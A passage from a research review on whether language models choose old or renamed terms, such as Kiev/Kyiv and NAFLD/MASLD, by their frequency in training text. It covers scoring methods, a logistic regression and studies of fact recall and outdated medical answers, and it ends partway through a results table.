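Scoring each term by the geometric mean of its token probabilities can make the less likely term look preferred. Suppose that "Kiev" is one token with a probability of 0.12, while "Kyiv" is two tokens, "Ky" with 0.04 and "iv" with 0.99. The total probability of "Kyiv" is 0.04 × 0.99, or about 0.04, so the model would write "Kiev" about three times as often. But the geometric mean for "Kyiv" is 0.20, which is higher than the 0.12 for "Kiev".

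Averaging a term's score over its tokens can favour terms with more tokens, because the end of a word is often almost certain once the model has written the beginning. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Finance" after "Business &". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural verbs and found that, after early training, the averaged score always favoured the two-token verb.

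The total is the better measure for testing the frequency hypothesis because it is the probability that the model writes the whole term, and a corpus count is also of whole terms.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, dealt with length differently. They compared American and British versions of the same sentence and, for their strictest test, kept only pairs with equal numbers of tokens. All ten models still gave the British version a lower probability per token. Applying the same restriction to renamed things would discard many pairs, since few old and new disease names have the same length. It might also remove many of the pairs whose counts differ most, because rarer words often take more tokens. For example, when the two varieties use different words for the same thing, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the American word into an average of 2.21 tokens and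 the British one into 2.57.

The probabilities of a term's spelling variants need to be added, just like their counts. *RBCorr* does this for responses with and without a leading space. If one term is the beginning of another, the shorter term's probability includes the longer one's, so the probability of "autism" includes that of "autism spectrum disorder".

### Questions and answers that are hard to score

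Before collecting free answers, Nayeem and Rafiei removed every question that contained a word from their list of 1,813 American and British pairs, so that the prompt would not influence the choice of term. For renamed diseases, removing the names may not be enough, because "steatotic" in a question still points towards MASLD and "nonalcoholic" towards NAFLD. A description of a patient is more neutral, but if the disease was also redefined, the patient must meet both definitions. Otherwise the model might choose a term because only that one fits.

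Many answers contain both terms, as in "MASLD, formerly known as NAFLD". Suppose that 40 of 100 answers use only the current term, 25 use only the old one, 30 present the current term and mention the old one in brackets, and 5 use neither. The current term's share is 40/65, or 62%, without the mixed answers, and 70/95, or 74%, if they count as current. The second figure is more reasonable here because those 30 answers present the current term as the disease's name. An answer that used "NAFLD (now also called MASLD)" and then "NAFLD" throughout would be better labelled as old. A study should set these rules before looking at the answers and report the result with and without the mixed ones.

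The old term can still be correct, as when describing a 2015 trial of NAFLD patients. Questions that test use of the current term therefore need to be about the present, and the scorer needs an accepted answer for each. A separate set of historical questions would show whether a model keeps the old term where it is correct or replaces it everywhere.

### Separating old answers from invented ones

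Scoring answers only as current or not current treats an old name and an invented name as the same error. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts that change over time, namely who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each query specifies a year between 2010 and 2026. A program compares the model's answer with a dated list, from the public database Wikidata, of everyone who has held the position, and assigns the answer to one of five states.

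| State | Did the fact change after the training cutoff? | What the model names | Example from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba instead of Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique |
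| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf instead of Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić instead of Jelavić |

Counting every wrong answer about a changed fact as outdated would greatly exaggerate how often the models gave old facts. Of Llama 2's 1,219 wrong answers about such facts, 355 named a former holder and 864 matched nobody on the list. Former holders made up 48% of these errors for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Qwen 2.5.

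For all six models, the most common result was a wrong answer about an unchanged fact that fit none of the five states. This category held between 1,611 and 2,682 of the 3,511 answers, but Elbadry and colleagues used it only to balance their training data. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might give fewer of these answers.

Applying the scheme to terms means replacing the list of office holders with a list of names, each with the date it was adopted and the body that adopted it. The body matters because different authorities adopt a change at different times, as news organisations did with Kyiv. Several names can also be in use at once, whereas only one governor holds office at a time. An answer of "MAFLD" is neither the old term nor the current one, so it needs its own category. Answers that give both terms also need their own category, as do general descriptions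 such as "fatty liver".

The matching rules also need to be stricter than those of Elbadry and colleagues, who accept a surname or even a single matching word. That is sensible when the answer is a person, but the words "fatty liver disease" would match both NAFLD and MAFLD. Their 73 automated tests check that the program follows its rules, not that the rules suit other kinds of answers.

Anachronism is the most relevant state for the frequency hypothesis. If a name changed well before the training cutoff, the training text probably contained both names, and their counts might explain why the model uses the old one. Counts can't explain this if the change came after the cutoff. Anachronisms were common in the answers about office holders, where Gemma 2 9B gave 545 of them and 763 stable-correct answers. An anachronism about a governor is false, but "Kiev" still refers to the right city, so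 answers about terms are better scored as "current" or "superseded" than as "right" or "wrong". Elbadry and colleagues say that gradual changes, such as shifts in scientific consensus or norms, need new methods of evaluation.

### The regression

For pair i, the test is

logit P(current term)ᵢ = a + b × ln(count ratioᵢ) + controls.

The logit of P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that the model chooses the current term over the old one. The controls are the number of years since the change, the domain (such as medicine or place names), the model and the prompt. Without the controls, the equation is equivalent to

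P / (1 − P) = eᵃ × rᵇ,

where r is the count ratio.

The slope b measures how strongly the model's choice follows the counts. If b = 1 and a = 0, the odds equal the count ratio, so the model matches the proportions in the text. If b is above 1, the model favours the more common term by more than its share of the counts. If b is between 0 and 1, the model follows the counts only weakly. If b = 0, the counts make no difference.

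The intercept *a* measures the model's preference between the terms independent of their counts. When the two terms are equally common, the odds are eᵃ, so the model favours the current term if *a* is positive and the old one if *a* is negative. Recency weighting, instruction tuning or sentences that explain the change could make *a* positive.

Suppose a corpus has 90,000 mentions of the old term and 30,000 of the new one, so the count ratio is 1/3. With a = 0 and b = 1, the odds are also 1/3 and P(current) is 0.25. With b = 2, the odds are 1/9 and P(current) falls to 0.10. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, the odds are 4.48 × 1/3, or 1.49, and P(current) is about 0.60. Here the model mostly uses the current term, although the corpus has three times as many mentions of the old one.

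The two terms are equally likely when r = e^(−a/b), which is 0.22 for a = 1.5 and b = 1. In the earlier example of a sudden switch with text growing at a rate of 0.2, the corpus reaches that ratio after about one year but takes 3.5 years to reach a ratio of 1. A moderate preference for the current term could therefore shorten the lag considerably.

The table shows P(current) at other ratios. The last column gives the term a model with a = 0 would write if the software always chose the most likely term.

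| Count ratio | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 2 | a = 1.5, b = 1 | Likeliest term when a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.31 | Old |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Old |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Old |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Current |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Current |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Current |

If a model always writes the most likely term, its answers switch abruptly even though the underlying probability changes gradually. Between ratios of 0.9 and 1.1, the probability in the second column rises by only five points, but the answer switches from one term to the other. Models with b = 1 and b = 2 would give identical answers, so these answers can't show how large b is. A regression on them would tend towards an infinitely steep slope.

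Random sampling keeps the relation gradual, but the temperature also affects the slope. When each term is a single token, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, a model with b = 1 would appear to have b = 2, and a would also double. To compare b with 1, researchers should use the model's own probabilities or sample from all tokens at T = 1.

Some details affect the estimate:

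- A count of zero has no logarithm. Yang and colleagues add 0.5 to each count, which would turn 0 new and 200 old mentions into a ratio of 0.5/200.5, or about 0.0025.
- Random errors in the counts usually make b look smaller than it is.
- Asking six models about 40 pairs with four prompts gives 960 measurements but still only 40 pairs. The analysis has to treat measurements of the same pair as related, or the result will look far more certain than it is.

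### The nearest published tests

Houghton and colleagues ran a regression much like this one on 594 English phrases, each with two nouns, and eight models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. They predicted the log odds of a model putting the nouns in alphabetical order from that order's share in Google's book data, the phrase's overall frequency, and a score for general tendencies such as putting short words first. The share in the book data predicted the preferences of all eight models. The general tendencies had no clear effect on any of the models, although they do influence people.

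Houghton and colleagues used the share itself rather than the logarithm of a ratio, so their estimated slopes, from 3.1 to 5.6, are not values of b. On their scale, a model that matched the proportions exactly would have a slope of 4 near an even split, and more if many phrases were close to 0 or 100%. The results are therefore roughly consistent with matching but can't confirm it. In seven of the eight models, the share had a stronger effect for more frequent phrases. A study of terms should therefore also include the combined count of both terms, since a model's choice of name may follow the ratio less closely for a fungus with 300 mentions than for a city with three million.

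Yang and colleagues compared the two shares directly for 75 pairs of concepts, using eight languages and six models. The models usually preferred the same order as the corpus, but their preference was often too strong or too weak. In Turkish and Indonesian especially, many predictions were on the right side of 50% but far from the corpus share. This suggests that counts may be better at predicting which term a model prefers than how often it will use that term.

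Neither study counted phrases in the models' own training text. Researchers led by Yuan He of Oxford did count them, according to Ai2 (2025). They gave language models pairs of equivalent statements, such as that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl and that Raúl has a sibling named Diego. The models often preferred one version, and the preference correlated with how often the names occurred in Dolma, the training text of an earlier OLMo. All three studies compared alternatives that are both correct and that no authority had declared out of date, so the studies can't show how large *a* would be for superseded terms.

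Separating a from b requires comparing pairs with different ratios, because one total for the corpus and one for the model would fit many combinations of the two. The model's choice for each word might follow that word's own count, or the model might have a general preference for American English. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei found that American spellings made up 77% of the matched spellings in a sample of Dolma, and that 79% of GPT-4o's answers to one set of questions were mainly American. The similarity would be weak evidence about b even if the two measures matched. They don't, since the first is a share of words and the second a share of answers, and GPT-4o's training text is private.

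### What counts as prediction

A regression can fit the pairs used to estimate it and still fail on new ones. A stronger test is to estimate a and b on some pairs and predict the model's choices for the rest. All questions and spellings for a pair must stay in the same group. Yang and colleagues split their data this way in a separate experiment on the models' internal activity, keeping all eight language versions of a phrase together. Elbadry and colleagues likewise kept all queries about one fact together.

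Predicting an entire domain left out of the regression is harder. For example, one could estimate the slope on cities and species, then use it to predict which terms the model uses for diseases. If those predictions fail, the slope may reflect how people write about places rather than a general property of the model.

The predictions also need to be more accurate than simple rules. If a model uses the current term in 80% of cases, always predicting the current term is right 80% of the time, and a regression that is right 82% of the time adds very little. Other useful rules are to always predict the old term, or to predict from only the number of years since the change. The last rule may do well because terms introduced longer ago have had more time to accumulate in text and to enter textbooks, style guides and instruction-tuning examples.

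Elbadry and colleagues encountered a similar problem with dates. They trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. Changed facts were concentrated in queries about recent years, so the classifier could partly succeed by recognising the year in the question. When they tested it only on years after the cutoff, its score fell by an average of 0.07, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but stayed well above chance. A study of terms should likewise test whether count ratios improve predictions among changes of about the same age.

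A rank correlation can miss errors in the predicted shares. Suppose the regression predicts shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for three pairs and the model's real shares are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The ranking is perfect, but every prediction is too low by 0.2, and this error affects a test of whether b equals 1. Yang and colleagues therefore report both the correlation and the average absolute error. The logarithmic penalty from pretraining is another option, since it is large for confident mistakes. When 80% of choices are current, predicting 0.8 every time gives an average penalty of 0.50, and a regression based on counts should have a lower penalty on new pairs.

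### Counts and acceptance

Counts depend partly on what people think of a change. When doctors accept a new name, they write it more often, and the count ratio rises. They also put it in guidelines, Wikipedia editors move the article to the new title, and people who write examples for instruction tuning use it. Any of these could lead a model to use the new name, but the regression would attribute the whole effect to the counts.

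Researchers can partly separate the effect of frequency from that of acceptance by measuring acceptance in another way and including it as a rival predictor. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar with OLMo's open corpus. The number of times a person or thing appeared in the training text correlated strongly with its popularity on Wikipedia. The models' judgments of popularity were closer to the training counts than to the Wikipedia figures, especially when the models compared two things at a time. This suggests that training counts are the better predictor, but judging how famous something is differs from choosing its name.

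For terms, a rival predictor could be the current term's share of text from the latest year before the cutoff, or a survey of specialists. The term's share in the latest year can differ greatly from its share of all the text, as in the earlier example of a five-year transition, and that difference would help to show whether a model follows current practice or the accumulated text.

The most informative pairs are those in which the official term is still rarer than the older one, as MASLD probably was in text collected up to mid-2025. When the official term is more common, a model that follows the counts and a model that follows the authorities give the same answer, so these pairs can't distinguish the two.

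Some new names are rare because specialists reject them, as with the proposed split of *Cryptococcus gattii*. A model's use of the old name may then reflect expert opinion as well as the counts. The clearest cases are pairs where almost all specialists have adopted the new name, but the old one is still more common because of older text.

Another approach is to put the same question to models trained on different text. Elbadry and colleagues did this with pairs of models, using questions about facts that had changed between the two training cutoffs. Their classifiers scored the older model higher for outdated knowledge at least 97.5% of the time. Because both models got the same question, its wording and the fame of the person could not explain the difference. A study of terms could compare two open models whose corpora have different ratios of an old term to its replacement, although the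 models would also differ in size, training method and the age of their text.

Restricting the test to rare official terms leaves fewer pairs and a narrower range of ratios, which makes the estimate of b less precise. Suppose that the model's log odds typically fall 1.5 from the regression line and that ln(count ratio) has a standard deviation of 0.7 among these pairs. With 10 pairs, the margin of error for b would be about 1.3, too wide to distinguish b = 1 from b = 2. With 40 pairs, it would be about 0.7, just narrow enough to distinguish them.

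## Correlational studies of fact frequency and recall

Language models recall a fact more reliably when it is more common in their training text. Researchers have found this for arithmetic, trivia, facts in twelve languages, scholarly references and new Korean words. These findings support the frequency hypothesis only indirectly, because most of them relate how often one fact appears to whether a model can recall it. A model may know both an old term and its replacement, and still have to choose between them. Only one of the studies covered here used the ratio of two names' counts to predict which name a model would choose. It tested comparisons such as which of two countries is larger, so the names referred to different things, unlike an old term and its replacement.

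### Early work on arithmetic and trivia

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested models trained on the Pile to see how well they did arithmetic and unit conversion, and counted how often the terms in each problem occur in the Pile. In some cases accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent 10% of terms than for the rarest 10%. A model that had fully learned the rules of arithmetic should not show such a gap, because the rules are the same for common and rare numbers. However, common numbers tend to be small or round, which may make some problems easier.

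Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Software matched names in the text to entries in a database, so different names for the same person counted together. They tested the GPT-Neo family, trained on the Pile, and the BLOOM family, trained on the multilingual corpus ROOTS. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

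Counts of only the subject or only the answer also correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Common names predicted accuracy only because they tend to appear alongside many other names. By analogy, the total count of "steatotic" may matter less than how often the word appears in descriptions of the patients a question is about.

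The counts were imprecise. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts might also be harder. To check this, they looked at human answers and found that people did best on questions with few relevant documents. But these people had a Wikipedia article in front of them, so the result doesn't show that the rare questions are equally easy to answer from memory.

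Kandpal and colleagues got stronger evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly changed on questions that had few, which both models answered badly. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, but this probably explains only part of the fall.

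This experiment compares training on many relevant documents with training on none. The equivalent for a renamed city would be to delete every document that mentions "Kyiv", after which a model would write "Kiev". The experiment does not show which name a model uses when both remain in the corpus and only their shares change.

Kandpal and colleagues also reported a result that is useful to researchers who have to substitute another corpus for a model's training data. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia. The rank correlations between collections were between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that was common in one was usually common in the others. However, these trivia facts were mostly not changing. The ratio of an old term to a new one could vary much more between collections, because it depends heavily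 on when each collection ends.

### Frequency across checkpoints and languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested published checkpoints of OLMo 7B, which are copies of the model saved during training. The test covered 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the location of France's capital. For each fact, they counted the documents in the model's training corpus, Dolma v1.7, that contain both the subject and the answer.

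The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 20 and 41 billion tokens of training, reached 0.95 by about 125 billion, and was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion. English accuracy followed a similar path, reaching roughly 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improving after that.

The correlation of 0.93 describes averages, so it doesn't show that frequency almost determines whether the model recalls a particular fact. The model either recalls a fact or doesn't, so a probability of recall has to be calculated from a group of facts with similar frequencies, and grouping hides the exceptions. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall of individual facts by setting a threshold for each language and predicting that the model would recall any fact whose count was above it. The best thresholds gave the right prediction for 82%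 of facts in English, 84% in Greek and 60% in Spanish. The model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been almost as accurate.

The thresholds also varied widely, from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, partly because languages with the same alphabet share spellings. A document that contains "France" and "Paris" could be in English or French, and it counts for both. Several other languages also use the spelling "Kiev", so a count in a multilingual corpus includes text to which English stylebooks don't apply.

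The model also recalled many facts that were rare in the language of the question. In Catalan, for example, it recalled 384 facts whose counts were below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts were common, although this transfer was limited and mostly involved names of people, places and other specific things. A study of renamed places may therefore need to count occurrences in more than one language, but this is an inference, because Liu and colleagues measured transfer of facts from English, not the choice between two English names.

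### A formula for topic frequency and model size

Frequency has less effect on recall in models with more capacity to store rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and capacity in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference was real, and another model judged whether it was relevant. They multiplied the two scores to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

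For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters (in billions, judging by the size of the fitted values), and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the inverse of the logit and converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's predictions.

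| Parameters | 100 works | 10,000 works | 1 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold improves quality as much as increasing the number of works on the topic about 1,600-fold (1.48/0.46 ≈ 3.2, and 10^3.2 ≈ 1,600). Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic frequency raised this to 60%.

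Smith and colleagues explain the formula by interference. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions, so their representations overlap. More frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. A model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. The data fit this explanation, but Smith and colleagues say the data do not rule out other mechanisms that could produce a similar curve.

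The references also suggest that larger models recall rarer material. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Very small models repeated a few familiar items. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

The main weakness for the present question is that S is the number of works in OpenAlex, a public index of research, rather than a count from training text, and the training corpora of the tested models are private. A topic with more works also has more facts to learn, so S mixes the frequency of each fact with the number of facts. The fit treats all 384 combinations of model and topic as independent, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Smith is a co-founder of the service that checked the references,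 so the other four authors tested it against human raters. The raters agreed with it 94.4% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference as real.

### New words, age and mentions

Models are bad at new words, such as terms that officials have only just adopted. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and expressions, dated the first known use of each, and tested whether 21 models could define them. Commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those that appeared after it. Models can define some words they have never seen because their parts reveal the meaning.

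The results near the cutoff are the most relevant to recent renamings. Kim and colleagues compared five models over time, and each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. A model whose training text ended in late 2023 might therefore write "NAFLD" because it had barely learned "MASLD", regardless of which term it would use if it had learned both well.

In a joint analysis of five models from 2025 and 2026, accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points for each year since a word first appeared and by 5.5 points for each unit of the logarithm of its mentions. Each factor helped to predict accuracy when the other was held constant. The mentions came from a collection of 12.8 million Korean documents, mostly from 2017 to 2024, which is not the models' training text. Age may partly stand in for mentions that this collection missed, since an older word has had more time to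 appear elsewhere. Similarly, a regression on count ratios and years since a change could attribute an effect of frequency to the years if the counts came from a stand-in corpus. Counts from the model's own training text would reduce this problem.

Some words are much easier to guess from their parts than others. GPT-5 defined 74% of the easily understood words about institutions but only 21% of the opaque ones. A reader can work out much of what "metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease" means from the name, but *Pichia kudriavzevii* is meaningless to anyone who doesn't already know it. Two renamings with the same count ratio could therefore produce different results.

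Defining a word is also harder than using it. In another task, the models chose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence, and they were right 85.9% of the time even for words they had failed to define. Studies that test definitions may therefore underestimate how well a model can use a new term, although this task listed the new word among the options and an ordinary question would not.

Most of these Korean words have no official predecessor. Kim and colleagues measured whether models had learned a word, which they must do before they can choose it over an older one.

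### Choosing between two names

The closest evidence about how models choose between terms comes from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but in OLMo 2's training text France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that picks the more frequent name will therefore get this question wrong.

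Chan and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict which of two names a model would pick. One predictor was the logarithm of the ratio between the names' counts, as in the regression for old and current terms. The others were the order of the names in the question and the logarithm of the ratio between the true values, here the two areas. They measured each predictor's importance by how much less accurate the regression became without it. For each checkpoint, they counted names only in the text the model had processed by then.

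They first trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on text from OLMo 2's corpus plus a small number of artificial comparison sentences. The models initially picked the more frequent name, then favoured a position in the question, and finally picked the correct answer. The frequency phase peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by 1,000, regardless of how many comparison sentences the data contained. Without enough of these sentences, the models never reached the final phase. When comparisons made up 1% of the data, the models skipped the position phase.

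To test whether frequency caused the first phase, Chan and colleagues chose training passages so that all countries appeared about equally often. This made the phase much weaker. This result is better evidence than a correlation, but choosing different passages also changes the subjects they cover. For example, removing many passages about the United States also removes a lot of text about politics.

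The same order appeared in OLMo 2, which had trained only on ordinary text. Chan and colleagues tested nine kinds of comparison, each in both directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the first available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. The early preference therefore doesn't just reflect large countries appearing more often in text.

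For the question about country size, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed in the position phase until the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model began to use the true areas after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion tokens. Frequency still had some effect late in training, at least in the small models, which were more accurate when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

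A large model that no longer favors the more frequent name when comparing countries may still favor frequent old terms, because training rewards different things in the two tasks. Texts that compare France and Brazil almost always say that Brazil is larger, so picking France because its name is more frequent leads to worse predictions, which training corrects. But when a text from 2010 uses "Kiev", predicting "Kiev" is correct. For a choice of term, pretraining therefore rewards matching the frequencies, unless something else in the passage, such as its date or subject, shows which term is coming.

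Chan and colleagues' questions also include both country names, whereas a test of unprompted use leaves out both terms. They added together the counts for all the names of a country, such as "United States" and "U.S.A.", while a study of terms has to count each name separately. Their experiment therefore supports using a log count ratio to study choices, but it can't provide the slope for old and current names.

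### When answers compete

Old and current facts compete more directly in Marjanović and colleagues' DYNAMICQA dataset. The researchers argue that if a fact changes, the training text will contain several answers, and the model will assign some probability to each. They measured change by the number of times editors had altered the fact in Wikidata, and compared 2,495 facts that had been altered with 2,500 that had not.

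The researchers gave each model a passage that supported an answer, sometimes after replacing that answer with a different one. They called a model "persuaded" if it switched to the passage's answer and "stubborn" if it kept its original answer.

| Model | Persuaded, unchanged facts | Persuaded, changing facts | Stubborn, unchanged facts | Stubborn, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
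| Mistral 7B | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

All three models were easier to persuade about facts that had not changed. The number of edits predicted persuasion better than popularity did, but all the predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation. By analogy, including a disease's current name in a question might be less effective when the training text contains several rival names, such as NAFLD, MAFLD and MASLD.

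However, the evidence that the models stored competing answers is weak. Marjanović and colleagues expected answers about changing facts to vary more when the models were given no passage. These answers varied slightly more for Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly less for Llama 2. Without a passage, the models answered only 7% to 13% of questions correctly, so much of the variation probably came from guessing. Wikidata edits can also correct mistakes rather than record changes in the world. The dataset doesn't record how often each answer appears in the training text, so it can't show whether the models tend to give the more frequent answer.

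*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examines the relative frequency of paired facts whose prompts share most of their wording but differ in one detail. When one fact is much more common, a model may overlook the detail that points to the rarer fact and give the common fact's answer. The rate of these errors rises linearly with the logarithm of the common fact's relative frequency, so going from 10 to 100 times as common adds as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000 times.

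A question about current terminology can have this structure. "What did doctors call this liver disease in 2015?" and "What do doctors call this liver disease in 2026?" are nearly identical, and only the year indicates whether the answer is NAFLD or MASLD. If overshadowing applies to terms, a model will tend to answer both questions with the more common name, regardless of the year. A researcher could test this by asking about the same disease in different years and checking whether the answers change. The overshadowing result does not apply directly to a question with no date or other clue, because there is no detail to overlook.

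Overshadowing also increases with model size. This can be consistent with the finding that larger models recall rarer facts, because a larger model may recall a rare fact when the question is clearly about it but still give the common one when the prompts for the two facts are similar.

### From recall to choice

Recall can influence a choice of term in a simple way: a model can't use a name that it fails to retrieve. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these studies. Let R_o be the probability that the model can retrieve the old name for a given question, and R_c the probability that it can retrieve the current one. If it can retrieve both, it uses the current name with probability k. If it can retrieve only one, it uses that one. Assuming that success with one name doesn't affect success with the other, and leaving out answers with neither name, the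 current name's share is

P(current) = R_c(1 − R_o + kR_o) / (R_o + R_c − R_oR_c).

Suppose a small model retrieves the old name 90% of the time and the current name 30% of the time, while a large model retrieves the old name 99% of the time and the current name 90% of the time. The table shows how often each model would use the current name.

| Choice when the model can retrieve both names | Small model | Large model |
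|---|---|---|
| Current name 10% of the time (k = 0.1) | 6% | 10% |
| No preference (k = 0.5) | 18% | 45% |
| Current name 90% of the time (k = 0.9) | 29% | 81% |

The small model mostly uses the old name even if it strongly prefers the current one. The studies of recall help explain this because they relate R_c to frequency. The large model's answers depend almost entirely on k, which those studies don't measure. If R_o and R_c were both 1, P(current) would equal k.

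A law about recall can therefore predict which term a model uses only if models often fail to retrieve the current term. That is plausible for small models, rarely mentioned fungi and names adopted shortly before the training cutoff, but much less so for "Kyiv" in a recent large model. For a term like "Kyiv", the frequency hypothesis also requires k to follow the count ratio. If the old name were nine times as common and the model matched the proportions in its training text, k would be 0.1. If the model had learned that newspapers and governments now prefer the current name, k could be 0.9 at the same ratio.

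The slope in a recall study can't replace a measurement of k either. In Smith and colleagues' formula, multiplying a topic's works by ten adds 0.46 to the logit, so the odds rise with S to the power of 0.2. Suppose the formula applied to each term separately, and the odds of using the current term equaled its recall odds divided by the old term's. Model size would cancel out, and the odds of using the current term would be the ratio of new to old mentions, raised to the power of 0.2. With nine old mentions for every new one, the model would use the current term 39% of the time, compared with 10% if it matched the proportions. Nothing in the recall data justifies treating the ratio of recall odds as the odds of use, and doing so gives a very different answer from the pretraining formula.

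Model size could also affect the choice in either direction. Larger models retrieve rare names more often, which should help a current term that is still uncommon. They may also make better use of dates and explanations, much as the larger OLMo 2 models learned to use the true areas of countries. But larger models may also reproduce the proportions in their training text more accurately or, as the overshadowing law would predict, overlook dates more often. Either could favour a common old term.

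The OLMo 2 family would allow a fairly direct test, since its main pretraining corpus is public and its models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers could ask every model the same neutral questions and separately check whether it can supply the current name when asked. For the terms a model knows, they could then estimate how closely its choices follow the count ratio. If larger models use current terms more often only because they know more of them, choices among known terms should follow the ratio about equally closely at every size. If larger models instead rely more on dates or explicit statements about the change, this relation should weaken as model size increases. Experiments that insert facts during training could then test whether changing the counts changes the choice.

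## Model answers about revised medical findings and renamed things

Several studies have tested whether language models give outdated medical answers. Most of them concern findings and recommendations, so they are relevant to names only by analogy. A few tests of species and place names are closer to the question, although most had other purposes. None of the studies covered here counts how often an old and a new name appear in a model's training text and then checks which one the model uses.

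### Cochrane reviews with changed verdicts

Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which assess the combined evidence from studies on a medical question. It updates many reviews as new trials appear, and some updates reach a different conclusion. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used these changes to test models for outdated knowledge. They collected the Cochrane abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024, then used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information.

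This produced 16,501 questions. Cochrane had never updated 12,122 of the reviews. The other 4,379 formed 1,535 groups, each on a single question, and the verdict had changed in 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand. In a random sample of 100 from the full set, they considered 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

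Eight models answered the questions from memory. For the 512 changed questions, Vladika and colleagues compared the answers with both the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three verdicts. These scores run from 0 to 100 and are lower when a model misses a verdict or gives it wrongly.

| Model | All questions | Changed questions, outdated verdicts | Changed questions, latest verdicts | Latest minus outdated |
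|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 | −0.2 |
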